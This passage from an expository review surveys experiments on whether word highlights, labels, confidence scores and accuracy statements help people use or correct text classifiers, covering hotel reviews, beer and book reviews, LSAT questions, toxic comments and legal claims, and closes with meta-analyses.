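F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages. The number p, usually 1, is added to that count so that a word that hasn't come up yet doesn't have a probability of zero. The totals cover all the words the classifier uses. To label a message, the classifier multiplies the probabilities of the message's words and takes into account how many messages each folder already has.

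EluciDebug shows these quantities to the user. For each message, a cloud of coloured words shows which words are evidence for which folder, with stronger evidence in larger type, and a bar chart shows the folder sizes. Another panel has a bar for every word the classifier uses. People can add and remove words there, or drag a word's bar upwards to raise its p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and "canadian" occurs there once. Its probability for that folder is (1 + 1) / (40 + 10), or 4%. If the user raises its p from 1 to 5, the probability becomes 6/54, or 11%, as if the word had occurred four more times.

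The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version that showed no explanations and only let them label messages. The classifier started with five labelled messages in each folder, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few others there.

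| | Explanations and word editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

During the session, the classifier used only selected words. For the labelling group, these were the ten words that a formula ranked as most informative. People with the full program chose their own, adding 34.5 words on average and removing 8.2, and they ended up with the better classifier. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group's were better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. When the groups were compared after equal numbers of actions, the labelling group was never ahead. Editing words therefore seems most worthwhile when labelled examples are scarce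 or expensive.

This experiment did have a control group, but that group had neither the explanations nor the editing tools, so either could have made the difference. In the test of understanding, participants had to explain why a classifier would put short messages about swimming or tennis in one folder or the other, and only the full-program group had a chart of the important words to look at. The chart may account for some of the largest gap in scores, 6.8 versus 2.8 out of 8, which was on words with no obvious link to the topic. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size.

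### When the flaw is harder to see

Many bad classifiers rely on sensible words but weigh them badly. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested whether people can recognize such a classifier. They used convolutional neural networks, which detect short, informative phrases. On Amazon reviews, the good network had an F1 score of 0.90 and the poor one 0.81. The poor network had gone through the training data once instead of eight times. On abstracts of scientific papers in computer science, mathematics and physics, the scores were 0.94 and 0.85. For this task, the poor network was trained on only one specialty from each field.

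In the first task, participants saw a text that both networks had given the same label, with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each network. They then said which network was more reasonable. A confident answer scored 1 if right and -1 if wrong, an unconfident answer scored 0.5 if right and -0.5 if wrong, and "no preference" scored 0. The participants were 367 crowdworkers for the reviews and 121 students and graduates in relevant subjects for the abstracts.

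Two other tasks used only the good network. In one, people saw only the highlighted fragments of a text that the network had labelled with more than 90% confidence, and guessed the label. A guess counted as correct if it matched the network's label, even if that label was wrong. In the other, the network's confidence was below 70%. People saw its label, the probabilities, and fragments for and against that label, but not the full text, and guessed the true label.

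The researchers compared seven explanation methods with two kinds of random highlights. These are the average scores for four of the nine:

| Source of highlights | Better network: reviews | Better network: abstracts | Network's label: reviews | Network's label: abstracts | True label: reviews | True label: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
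| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the network's output back through its layers to the words. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find influential phrases.

On the reviews, no method helped people find the better network. All nine averages were between −0.07 and 0.07, the best was not significantly different from random highlights, and workers who answered the same question agreed little more than chance. Random highlights are a fair baseline because the text and label were the same for both networks, so a person without highlights could only have guessed. On the abstracts, LRP's phrases helped somewhat when both networks were right (0.24), but not when both were wrong (−0.01).

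LIME was the best method for helping people guess the network's label but was close to useless for helping them choose between networks. It is good at finding words that fit the label, which makes a poor network look as reasonable as a good one. Its words led people to the network's answer even on reviews that the network had confidently mislabelled, with a score of 0.64. Participants also responded to features unrelated to quality. When two explanations were about equally sensible, they preferred the one with more highlighted text, and they sometimes marked down fragments that ran across the end of a sentence.

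In the third task, people struggled to correct an uncertain classifier from fragments alone. On reviews, every method scored between 0.47 and 0.60 when the network was right and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong, which is roughly what we would expect if people mostly accepted its label.

A later experiment with image classifiers also found that people struggled to choose with LIME. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 120 people to pick the most accurate of three neural networks, whose accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. All three gave the same labels to the five pictures shown, so only the explanations differed. The researchers had even selected pictures for which the better networks had more sensible explanations. People who saw LIME explanations were right about 38% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. People who saw heat maps from Grad-CAM,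 the image method behind Grad-CAM-Text, were right about 82% of the time. An online conversation with an expert raised the LIME figure to 53%, while people who spent 15 minutes rereading the material reached only 40%. So some of the difficulty was in understanding the display, and a clearer display or a chance to ask questions can help.

Repair is also harder when a classifier has no obvious flaws. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, combined experiments on people with simulations and found that, on average, letting users change which features a sentiment classifier relies on did not improve it. The changes could also make the classifier worse on new texts because they fitted the examples at hand too closely. The religion classifier had many header words and names that users could safely remove, but a sentiment classifier may have few. Some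 words that look wrong are also good evidence. "Problems", for example, can count in favour of a product because satisfied customers write "no problems", and a user who deletes it makes the classifier less accurate. In a study with 300 participants, Qu found that software can detect many such words and explain to people why they are predictive.

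## Judging reviews with highlighted words, with and without the classifier's answer

Most people who deal with a text classifier only need to decide how to label a text, perhaps with the classifier's help. They will never choose between two classifiers or retrain one. The help can include highlighted words, the predicted label, and a statement of how often the classifier is right. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) showed crowdworkers different combinations of these three, so we can estimate the effect of each.

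### The experiment

The participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels came from a collection by Ott and colleagues. Half were real TripAdvisor reviews, and crowdworkers wrote the other half about imagined stays. Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on the words in 80% of the reviews. It labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

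Each condition had 80 people who judged 20 reviews each, so each of the 320 reviews got five judgements per condition. Participants first practised on three reviews and saw the right answer after each. They then gave one answer per review, with any help already on the screen. They earned 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each right answer. A session took about 11 minutes on average.

Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest weights, positive or negative. They didn't need LIME to find these words because the classifier was linear. One group saw all ten in the same colour, and another saw a heatmap in which a darker blue meant a larger weight. Neither display showed whether a word was evidence for "genuine" or for "deceptive", because that could have given away the label. A third group saw no highlights but could compare the review with two similar ones from the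 training data, one genuine and one deceptive.

| Help on the screen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Classifier alone) | 87.0% |

Without help, people did about as well as chance. Both kinds of highlights raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount when there was no label. The similar reviews didn't raise accuracy significantly, although people who had them took the longest, at 14.4 minutes.

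Seeing the classifier's label raised people's accuracy by 10.8 points over working unaided, and adding the one-sentence statement about the classifier raised it by another 12.7. More surprisingly, the heatmap added 10.6 points when people could also see the label, but little when they couldn't.

### Why highlights alone helped so little

A reader who sees "my" and "location" highlighted in the same blue can tell that both words matter to the classifier, but not that they point in opposite directions. The direction can also be hard to make sense of. Few people would guess from the highlighting that "Chicago" is evidence that a review is deceptive. It is evidence because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places.

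The small gain from highlights may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and had "my" highlighted many times. A participant reported having "tried to match the pattern from the example", treating reviews with the most "My's" and "I's" as deceptive. This rule was sensible, since the classifier also counts both words as signs of deception. But the participant had learned it from one labelled example, and the highlights only made it easier to apply. Lai and Tan think the gain might have disappeared without the practice reviews.

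In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) first gave people a tutorial on the same reviews. Single-colour highlights still produced no significant gain, but red and green highlights that showed which label each word supported did. These colours nearly reveal the classifier's answer, because a linear classifier will usually call a review with mostly red words deceptive.

### Why the heatmap helped once people saw the label

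With the label on the screen, people can become more accurate by accepting more labels overall or by getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Call the second ability discernment, and measure it as the share of right labels that people accept minus the share of wrong labels that they accept. For a classifier that is 87% accurate,

accuracy = 0.13 + 0.74 × agreement + 0.226 × discernment

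The first two terms are Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for people who accept labels at random, in which case the third term is zero. According to this equation, ten more points of agreement raise accuracy by 7.4 points, while ten more points of discernment raise it by only 2.3.

People who saw the classifier's label and the heatmap agreed with the label on 78.7% of the reviews. They judged 72.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with the 71.2% expected if they had accepted the same share of labels at random. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones therefore added 1.3 percentage points to their accuracy. Based on these figures, they accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones.

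We also estimate that at least 9.3 points of the 10.6-point accuracy gain over the label alone came from people agreeing with the label more often. In every condition with a label, people accepted right labels at least somewhat more often than wrong ones, so the label-only group's accuracy of 61.9% means that it agreed with at most 66% of the labels. The heatmap therefore raised agreement by at least 12.6 points, which gives the 9.3-point minimum.

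Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, make the same objection to the 2019 results, that the classifier was so much better than the participants that anything that made people more willing to follow it would also make them more accurate. They note that the explanations and the accuracy statement made people accept more labels, whether right or wrong. They designed their own experiments so that people and model were about equally accurate.

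Lai and Tan are more optimistic, concluding from the gap between right and wrong labels that people can, to some extent, tell when the classifier is correct. But the gap was statistically significant in only two of the five conditions they compared, and the one with the real heatmap wasn't among them. Each condition had only about 208 judgements of wrong labels, so the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

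Work on other tasks suggests that explanations don't always add even this kind of gain. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of visual puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with four kinds of AI support. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. People who saw explanations written by a language model accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones.

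### Random highlights

An explanation might increase agreement because of what it contains, or because its presence makes the classifier look more credible. To separate these effects, Lai and Tan showed another group the label and a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random. These people agreed with the classifier 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for people shown the real heatmap.

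Random highlights therefore raised agreement by at least seven points over the label alone, more than half the effect of the real heatmap. People in the random group who called the hints useful were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. The hints included the label, so the people who found them useful may simply have been the ones who followed it.

The remaining 5.3 points must come from which words were highlighted and how dark they were. Lai and Tan take this as evidence that people can get valuable information from the weights. The difference is statistically significant, but agreement also rises when people accept wrong labels. Real highlights may mark words that make any label look more plausible, as LIME did for the networks trained on Amazon reviews. Even if people learned nothing about which labels were right, 5.3 more points of agreement would make them about four points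 more accurate. The gap in agreement between right and wrong labels was significant with random highlights, so there is no sign that the real ones made people better at spotting mistakes.

### What people make of a stated accuracy

Lai and Tan falsely told further groups that the same classifier was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, to see whether people adjust their behavior to the stated accuracy. They don't recommend giving people false figures in practice.

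People agreed with the classifier only slightly less often as its stated accuracy dropped from 87% to 50%. With two labels to choose from, a classifier that is 50% accurate is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who believes that figure should ignore the classifier. But people who were told it was 50% accurate followed it more than people who were told nothing about its accuracy, and they were significantly more accurate as a result. Lai and Tan connect this to earlier research in which ordinary people, and even doctors, struggled to act on numerical information.

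Adding "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the statement about 50% accuracy lowered agreement by about 10% and accuracy by about 7%, compared with the percentage alone. Accuracy fell because the claim was false, and people who took it seriously rejected labels that were usually right. Neither agreement nor accuracy was then significantly different from the results with no statement, so the new wording only cancelled the effect of mentioning a figure. People still didn't ignore a classifier that they had just read was no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues later used the same format for confidence scores, telling people that a prediction was correct "N times out of 10" on similar cases.

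The effect of stating a low accuracy may be specific to this experiment. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) also tested how laypeople respond to a model's stated accuracy. People predicted whether someone would want to see a date again, and agreed with the model in about 75% of cases when they weren't told its accuracy. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% didn't change how often they agreed, while 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%. This increase disappeared once people found out midway how accurate the model had actually been.

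Understanding the accuracy figure better may not be enough either. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to judge loan applications with help from a system that was 75% accurate. Explaining the figure with analogies didn't help people rely on the system more appropriately, and a second experiment with 248 people had the same result. They suspect that people underuse such systems because they overestimate their own skill. The hotel-review experiment offers little support for this, since 40% of participants guessed too low when asked how many of their 20 answers were right, and only 18% guessed too high. However, most groups had the classifier's help when they gave those answers, so we don't know how good they thought they were without it.

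### Human agency and the classifier's lead

Every group was less accurate than the classifier alone. Someone who accepted all 20 labels would have got 17.4 right on average, compared with 14.9 in the best group, and earned 5 cents more. The group with random highlights accepted too few labels to beat the classifier, however well it chose them, because beating it requires accepting more than 74%. Someone who accepted as many labels as the real heatmap group did, and rejected every wrong one, would have reached 91.7% accuracy.

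Lai and Tan wanted to improve people's decisions while leaving those decisions to people, rather than to get the highest possible accuracy. They placed their displays on a spectrum from full human agency to full automation. They argue that full automation is unacceptable for some decisions even if it is more accurate. They cite, for example, a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a computer's risk score should not determine how severe a sentence is. They consider the label with a heatmap a good compromise because it leads to nearly the same accuracy as the label with the 87% statement but puts less pressure on people to agree with the classifier.

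The heatmap probably does not preserve more agency than the accuracy statement, since people overruled the classifier about as rarely with either one. The statement was also true and gave people a good reason to follow the classifier, while highlighting random words would have had much of the heatmap's influence. Lai and Tan's worry about the statement does have some support, because people who saw it finished fastest, in 8.3 minutes on average, and may have read the reviews less carefully.

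The benefit of agreeing with the classifier more often also depends on it staying more accurate than people, and Lai and Tan warn against expecting 87% accuracy on deceptive text in general. Crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews in this classifier's training data by imagining a hotel stay. A dishonest reviewer could instead copy a genuine review word for word, and no classifier that uses only the text could tell the two apart.

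The table shows what would happen if people accepted labels at random and a display raised their agreement from 66% to 79%, roughly the heatmap's effect:

| Accuracy of the classifier | Person's accuracy at 66% agreement | Person's accuracy at 79% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 61.8% | 71.5% |
| 70% | 56.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 46.8% | 44.2% |

With a 70% accurate classifier, the same display improves people's accuracy about half as much. If the classifier is wrong more often than right, the display makes people less accurate than guessing would. People might notice that such a classifier is bad and stop following it, but participants in the 2019 experiment got no feedback after the practice reviews to help them do so.

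## Whether highlighted words help people catch the classifier's errors

The heatmap in Lai and Tan's experiment made people more accurate mostly by making them agree with a classifier that was far better than they were. That result doesn't show whether explanations help people notice when a classifier is wrong. A better test uses a classifier that is no better than the person, so that people can't improve just by accepting every label. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments, on tasks from spotting fake reviews to estimating house prices. They found none with complementary performance, where people and the AI together do better than either alone. In all eight, the AI was better than the people it was helping. They then ran three experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

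### Three tasks with an evenly matched model

The participants were 1,626 crowdworkers, about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same with book reviews. A third group answered four-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge. The model was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fine-tuned for each task.

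In pilot tests, people working alone judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues then picked 50 unambiguous reviews of each type so that the model was right on 84% of them. The model answered 65% of the 20 LSAT questions correctly, and people in the pilot answered 67% correctly.

Participants earned 5 cents for every review they judged correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right, or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Someone who accepted all 50 of the model's labels would get 42 right and earn $2.10, with no bonus, while someone who got 46 right would earn $2.80. The bonuses for the LSAT task had lower thresholds, and someone who copied the model would miss only the highest one. Participants found out after each answer whether it was right, so they could learn how far to trust the model.

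Everyone who had help saw the model's label and confidence score from the start and answered once. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw an explanation. RoBERTa's raw confidence scores were poor estimates of its accuracy, so the researchers adjusted them to match how often it was right. The experiments therefore test what explanations add to a label with a good confidence score.

### Explaining one label, two labels or a mixture

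The simplest explanation used LIME to highlight the words that supported the model's chosen label. A second version also highlighted, in another colour, the words that supported the opposite label. Someone who sees evidence against a label may be less likely to stop reading after the first highlighted phrase. In a pilot with beer reviews and a logistic regression classifier, explaining only the chosen label slightly raised people's accuracy when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong. Explaining both labels weakened this effect.

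Bansal and colleagues designed adaptive explanations to combine the advantages of highlighting words for one label and highlighting them for both. The person sees highlights for one label if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and for both labels if it is below. They set the threshold at the median confidence, about 89%, so 25 reviews fell on each side. For both beer and book reviews, 24 of the 25 high-confidence labels were right, compared with 18 of the 25 low-confidence ones.

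LIME's highlights might have been too poor to help, so another group saw adaptive explanations in which a researcher had picked a short, convincing phrase for each label. For the LSAT, people wrote all the explanations, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones. A researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers. Readers can't learn from these explanations how RoBERTa chose its answer, so the LSAT results concern the effect of persuasive explanations rather than faithful ones.

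### The results

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the average accuracy of each group:

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Label and confidence score | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Same, with one label explained | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
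| Same, with two labels explained | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Same, with adaptive explanations | 88% | 92% | 70% |
| Same, with adaptive phrases picked by a person | 89.5% | 91% | – |

The figures are accurate to about one percentage point. For example, the text of Bansal and colleagues' paper implies slightly over 89% for book reviews with the confidence score.

People working with the model were more accurate on all three tasks than either people or the model alone, a result known as complementary performance. But no group that saw explanations was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the label and confidence score. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between explaining one label and explaining two.

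On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation for one label did better than people who saw only the model's confidence when the model was right, and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. In the average for beer reviews, a small gain on the 42 reviews the model labelled correctly almost cancelled a larger loss on the eight it got wrong.

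The highlights could also add little to the confidence score. Seven of the model's eight mistakes on beer reviews were in the low-confidence half. A person who accepted all 25 high-confidence labels and judged the other 25 reviews with the usual unaided accuracy of 82% would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%, the same as the confidence-only group. The low-confidence reviews may be harder for people too, so the match is partly luck, but it shows how well a crude rule can work.

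Bansal and colleagues sorted 409 written answers from participants about how they had used the model. Ninety people mentioned the confidence score, and 24 of them gave a cut-off, typically between 80% and 100%, below which they distrusted the label. Of those who had seen explanations, 138 said they used them. Only 17 said they used them to check the model's reasoning, while 29 used them to get through the text faster.

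On beer reviews, more people found the better-looking explanations useful, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. In the same adaptive display, 53% found phrases picked by a researcher useful, and 38% found LIME's highlights useful.

### Why adaptive explanations did not raise accuracy

As intended, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with the model less often when it had low confidence than people who saw only one label explained. This didn't make them more accurate, and Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons why.

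One possible explanation is that people can doubt a label without knowing the right answer. Even in the low-confidence half, 18 of 25 labels were right. If people accept these labels at random, their expected accuracy on this half is 0.28 + 0.44 × agreement, so ten points less agreement lowers accuracy by 4.4 points. Less agreement raises accuracy only if most of the additional labels people reject are among the seven wrong ones. The second set of highlights may have made people more suspicious without helping them tell which labels were wrong.

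The other reason concerns the high-confidence half, where people saw the case for only one label. To find the one wrong label among the 25 there, a person had to read every review carefully, even though the model was confident and the highlights supported its label. Any method that relies on the model's confidence gives no warning of a confident mistake. Bansal and colleagues propose that the model could sometimes show the case against its own answer, even when the person already agrees with it.

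The display may have made it harder for people to judge the reviews independently. The label and highlights were on the screen before people had read the review, and many participants reported using the model's answer as a starting point. On the LSAT, where the model's answer was in a separate panel, more people solved the question first and then used the model as a check. Even with the separate panel, explanations didn't raise accuracy on the LSAT either.

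### Why book reviews behaved differently

On book reviews, explaining one label improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence-only display when the model was wrong, instead of lowering it. Each person saw eight wrong labels, so the gain was less than half a review per person and could be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone could correctly judge most of the book reviews that the model got wrong. They suggest that after seeing a few obvious mistakes, with feedback each time, participants may have learned to rely on the model less, so that even a convincing highlight had little influence.

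Participants' written answers fit this account. About 30% of the book-review participants in the sample said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One had followed the model's advice for a few rounds and "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". A beer-review participant got several reviews wrong alone and then accepted every label the model gave.

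The model also could not help as much on book reviews. Few of them were both hard for people and correctly classified by the model, whereas many beer reviews and LSAT questions were hard for people but not for the model. People's unaided accuracy was also highest on book reviews, which left less room to improve. However, Bansal and colleagues write later in the same article that the model's errors overlapped with people's more on book reviews than on the other tasks. That would explain the smaller benefit from help, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people could easily see the model's mistakes. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

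### Toxic comments and a model worse than the person

In the beer and book experiments, following the model blindly was about as good as working alone. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) set up a task in which following the model blindly was worse than working alone. Their 480 crowdworkers read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of people would find each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The researchers had already asked 54 other crowdworkers to rate each comment, and used those ratings as the right answers.

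Carton and colleagues deliberately picked comments that the model often misjudged. It predicted the right quarter for 86% of ordinary comments but only 37.5% of the 96 in the experiment. The researchers reasoned that an explanation is useful only if it leads people to overrule the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and that testing this requires many mistakes. They told participants that the model was "not entirely reliable" and paid them 5 cents for each right answer.

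The model consisted of two recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word. The first selected words and phrases, and the second made its prediction from that selection alone. The standard highlights marked the whole selection. They were faithful in that they showed all the text the second network received, but they didn't show why the first had selected it. Another version marked only the most toxic passage. A keyword version instead marked words to which a separate bag-of-words classifier gave high weights.

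Each group had 80 people, who judged 48 comments each:

| Help on the screen | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Rated too mild | Rated too toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and standard highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
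| Prediction and most toxic passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Seeing the model's prediction raised participants' agreement with it by ten points, even though the model was much less accurate than they were. Participants became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights of any type made no significant difference to accuracy or agreement. Carton and colleagues had enough participants to detect a five-point change in accuracy most of the time, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The observed differences between the four groups that saw a prediction were all under one point.

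Highlights changed which mistakes people made. When people didn't see the model's prediction, highlights led them to underrate the toxicity of more comments and overrate the toxicity of fewer, and both changes were significant. When people already saw the prediction, highlights shifted the errors in the same direction, but not significantly. This is probably because people focused on the highlighted words and treated the rest as harmless. Comments that the model classified as non-toxic had few or no highlights, and with highlights people agreed more with these predictions and less with predictions of toxicity. Without highlighted words, readers have nothing specific to dispute. Underrating toxicity matters in moderation because missing abuse may be worse than flagging a harmless comment.

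The only clear benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing the prediction alone slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding standard highlights cut the time per comment by 1.9 seconds, or about 16%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Carton and colleagues describe this as a lower mental burden, but they measured only time, and people may have been faster because they skipped the unmarked text. Simple keywords did about as well as highlights from the neural networks, so they may be enough for someone who mainly wants to save time.

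### Contract claims and people with domain expertise

Crowdworkers may fail to use explanations because they don't know the subject well enough to see what is wrong with them. In a 2024 experiment on confidentiality agreements, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested people who knew the subject. The participants had degrees in law and administration and worked in legal jobs, but they weren't specialists in machine learning. They decided whether each agreement supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

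The experiment had five versions with 35 to 40 people each. Participants had seven minutes per claim and could reveal the label from Flan-T5-3B if they chose. In one version, they then saw the agreement with the most influential 5%, 10% or 20% of its words highlighted. In another, they saw the three training examples that had most influenced the prediction, also with highlights. Both versions included the role, the "don't know" option and the feedback from the earlier versions.

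| Version | F1 points behind the model | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| Same, with an assigned role and a "don't know" option | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Same, with feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Same, with highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Training examples instead of highlights | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

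In every version, people with the model's help scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone. They were right on at most 28% of the claims that the model got wrong, and when both were wrong, people gave the model's wrong answer at least 80% of the time. The gap was partly because people often didn't look at the model's label. In the three versions without explanations, they revealed it for an average of 3.3 to 3.8 of the six claims.

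With highlights, people answered slightly more accurately when the model was right and clearly less accurately when it was wrong, compared with feedback alone. The beer reviews showed the same pattern, but the evidence for it here is weak. Each version produced about 220 answers, and a model with this error rate would be wrong on fewer than 30 of them. The drop in accuracy from 26.9% to 14.8% when the model was wrong could therefore be a difference of as few as three correct answers, from seven to four.

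Unlike in the beer experiment, the confidence score was no help. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found no correlation between it and whether the model was right. They also gave highlights to other language models and asked them to pick out the claims that Flan-T5-3B had probably got wrong. GPT-4o found 17.5% of the mistakes without highlights and 15% with them, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model found 10% without them and 5% with them. These are differences of one or two mistakes out of about 40, but the results don't suggest that the highlights contained a warning sign that people had overlooked.

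A follow-up with 43 people suggests why. Participants saw only claims the model had got wrong, and knew its label was probably incorrect. Several said the highlights led them to the right part of the agreement, so the model had apparently found the relevant passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Highlights can't reveal that type of mistake, because they look the same whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

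The follow-up also suggests that some of the "mistakes" may have been errors in the official labels. One of the researchers rechecked 29 answers and decided that the label was wrong for 11. With the corrections, the participants' F1 score on those claims rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the model's from 0% to 27.3%. The check favoured the participants, since the researcher changed a label only when persuaded by their reasoning. Still, if many of the model's supposed errors in the main experiment were also labelling errors, the 28% figure understates how well people resisted bad advice.

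The main experiment had no group working without the model under the same time limit, so it can't show whether the model helped these participants. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suspect that judging a difficult claim reliably takes so much effort that people who do it no longer need help. They would rather have people review only the claims that software flags as doubtful. By their estimate, reviewing all 2,091 claims in the test set would take 123 hours, while reviewing the model's 237 mistakes would take 14. The 14-hour figure assumes software that finds every mistake and raises no false alarms, but their best attempt found 30% of the mistakes.

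### How the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. To compare results from different tasks, it typically divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

In the beer reviews, the measured effect of highlights depends heavily on the comparison group. People with one-label highlights averaged 88%, and people working alone averaged 82%. With a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, that is a large effect of 6 / 6.6 = 0.91 standard deviations. But people who saw the label and confidence score without highlights averaged 89%, and relative to that group the effect of the same highlights is about −0.2.

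In a 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues compared people who had both an AI's answer and an explanation with two other groups. The people with explanations did better than people without any help, with an effect of 0.59, but that gain may have come from the answer rather than the explanation. When the comparison group also had the answer, the effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), so the data are compatible with a small harm or a modest benefit from explanations.

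This second comparison includes only three text results, all from Carton and colleagues, with effects of −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01. The 2022 analysis counts confidence scores as explanations, and Bansal and colleagues showed a score to everyone who had help, so their experiments enter only the comparison with unaided people. The analysis also reports an effect of 0.72 for text, but that is relative to no help, so it isn't evidence that explanations work especially well on text.

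*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23. This shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, and 0.12 with confidence scores and 0.29 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparisons with and without explanations or confidence scores are between experiments with different tasks and models, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that adds an explanation to one group's display.

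Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an article that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the LSAT participants were worse than RoBERTa but beat it with its help.

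The most recent of these analyses is Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which covers 27 articles and allows a more precise estimate. The pooled results line up as follows:

| Comparison | 2022 analysis | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer with explanation, against no help | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| AI answer with explanation, against AI answer without | 0.07 | – | 0.09 |
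| Person and AI with explanation, against the better of the two alone | – | −0.25 | – |

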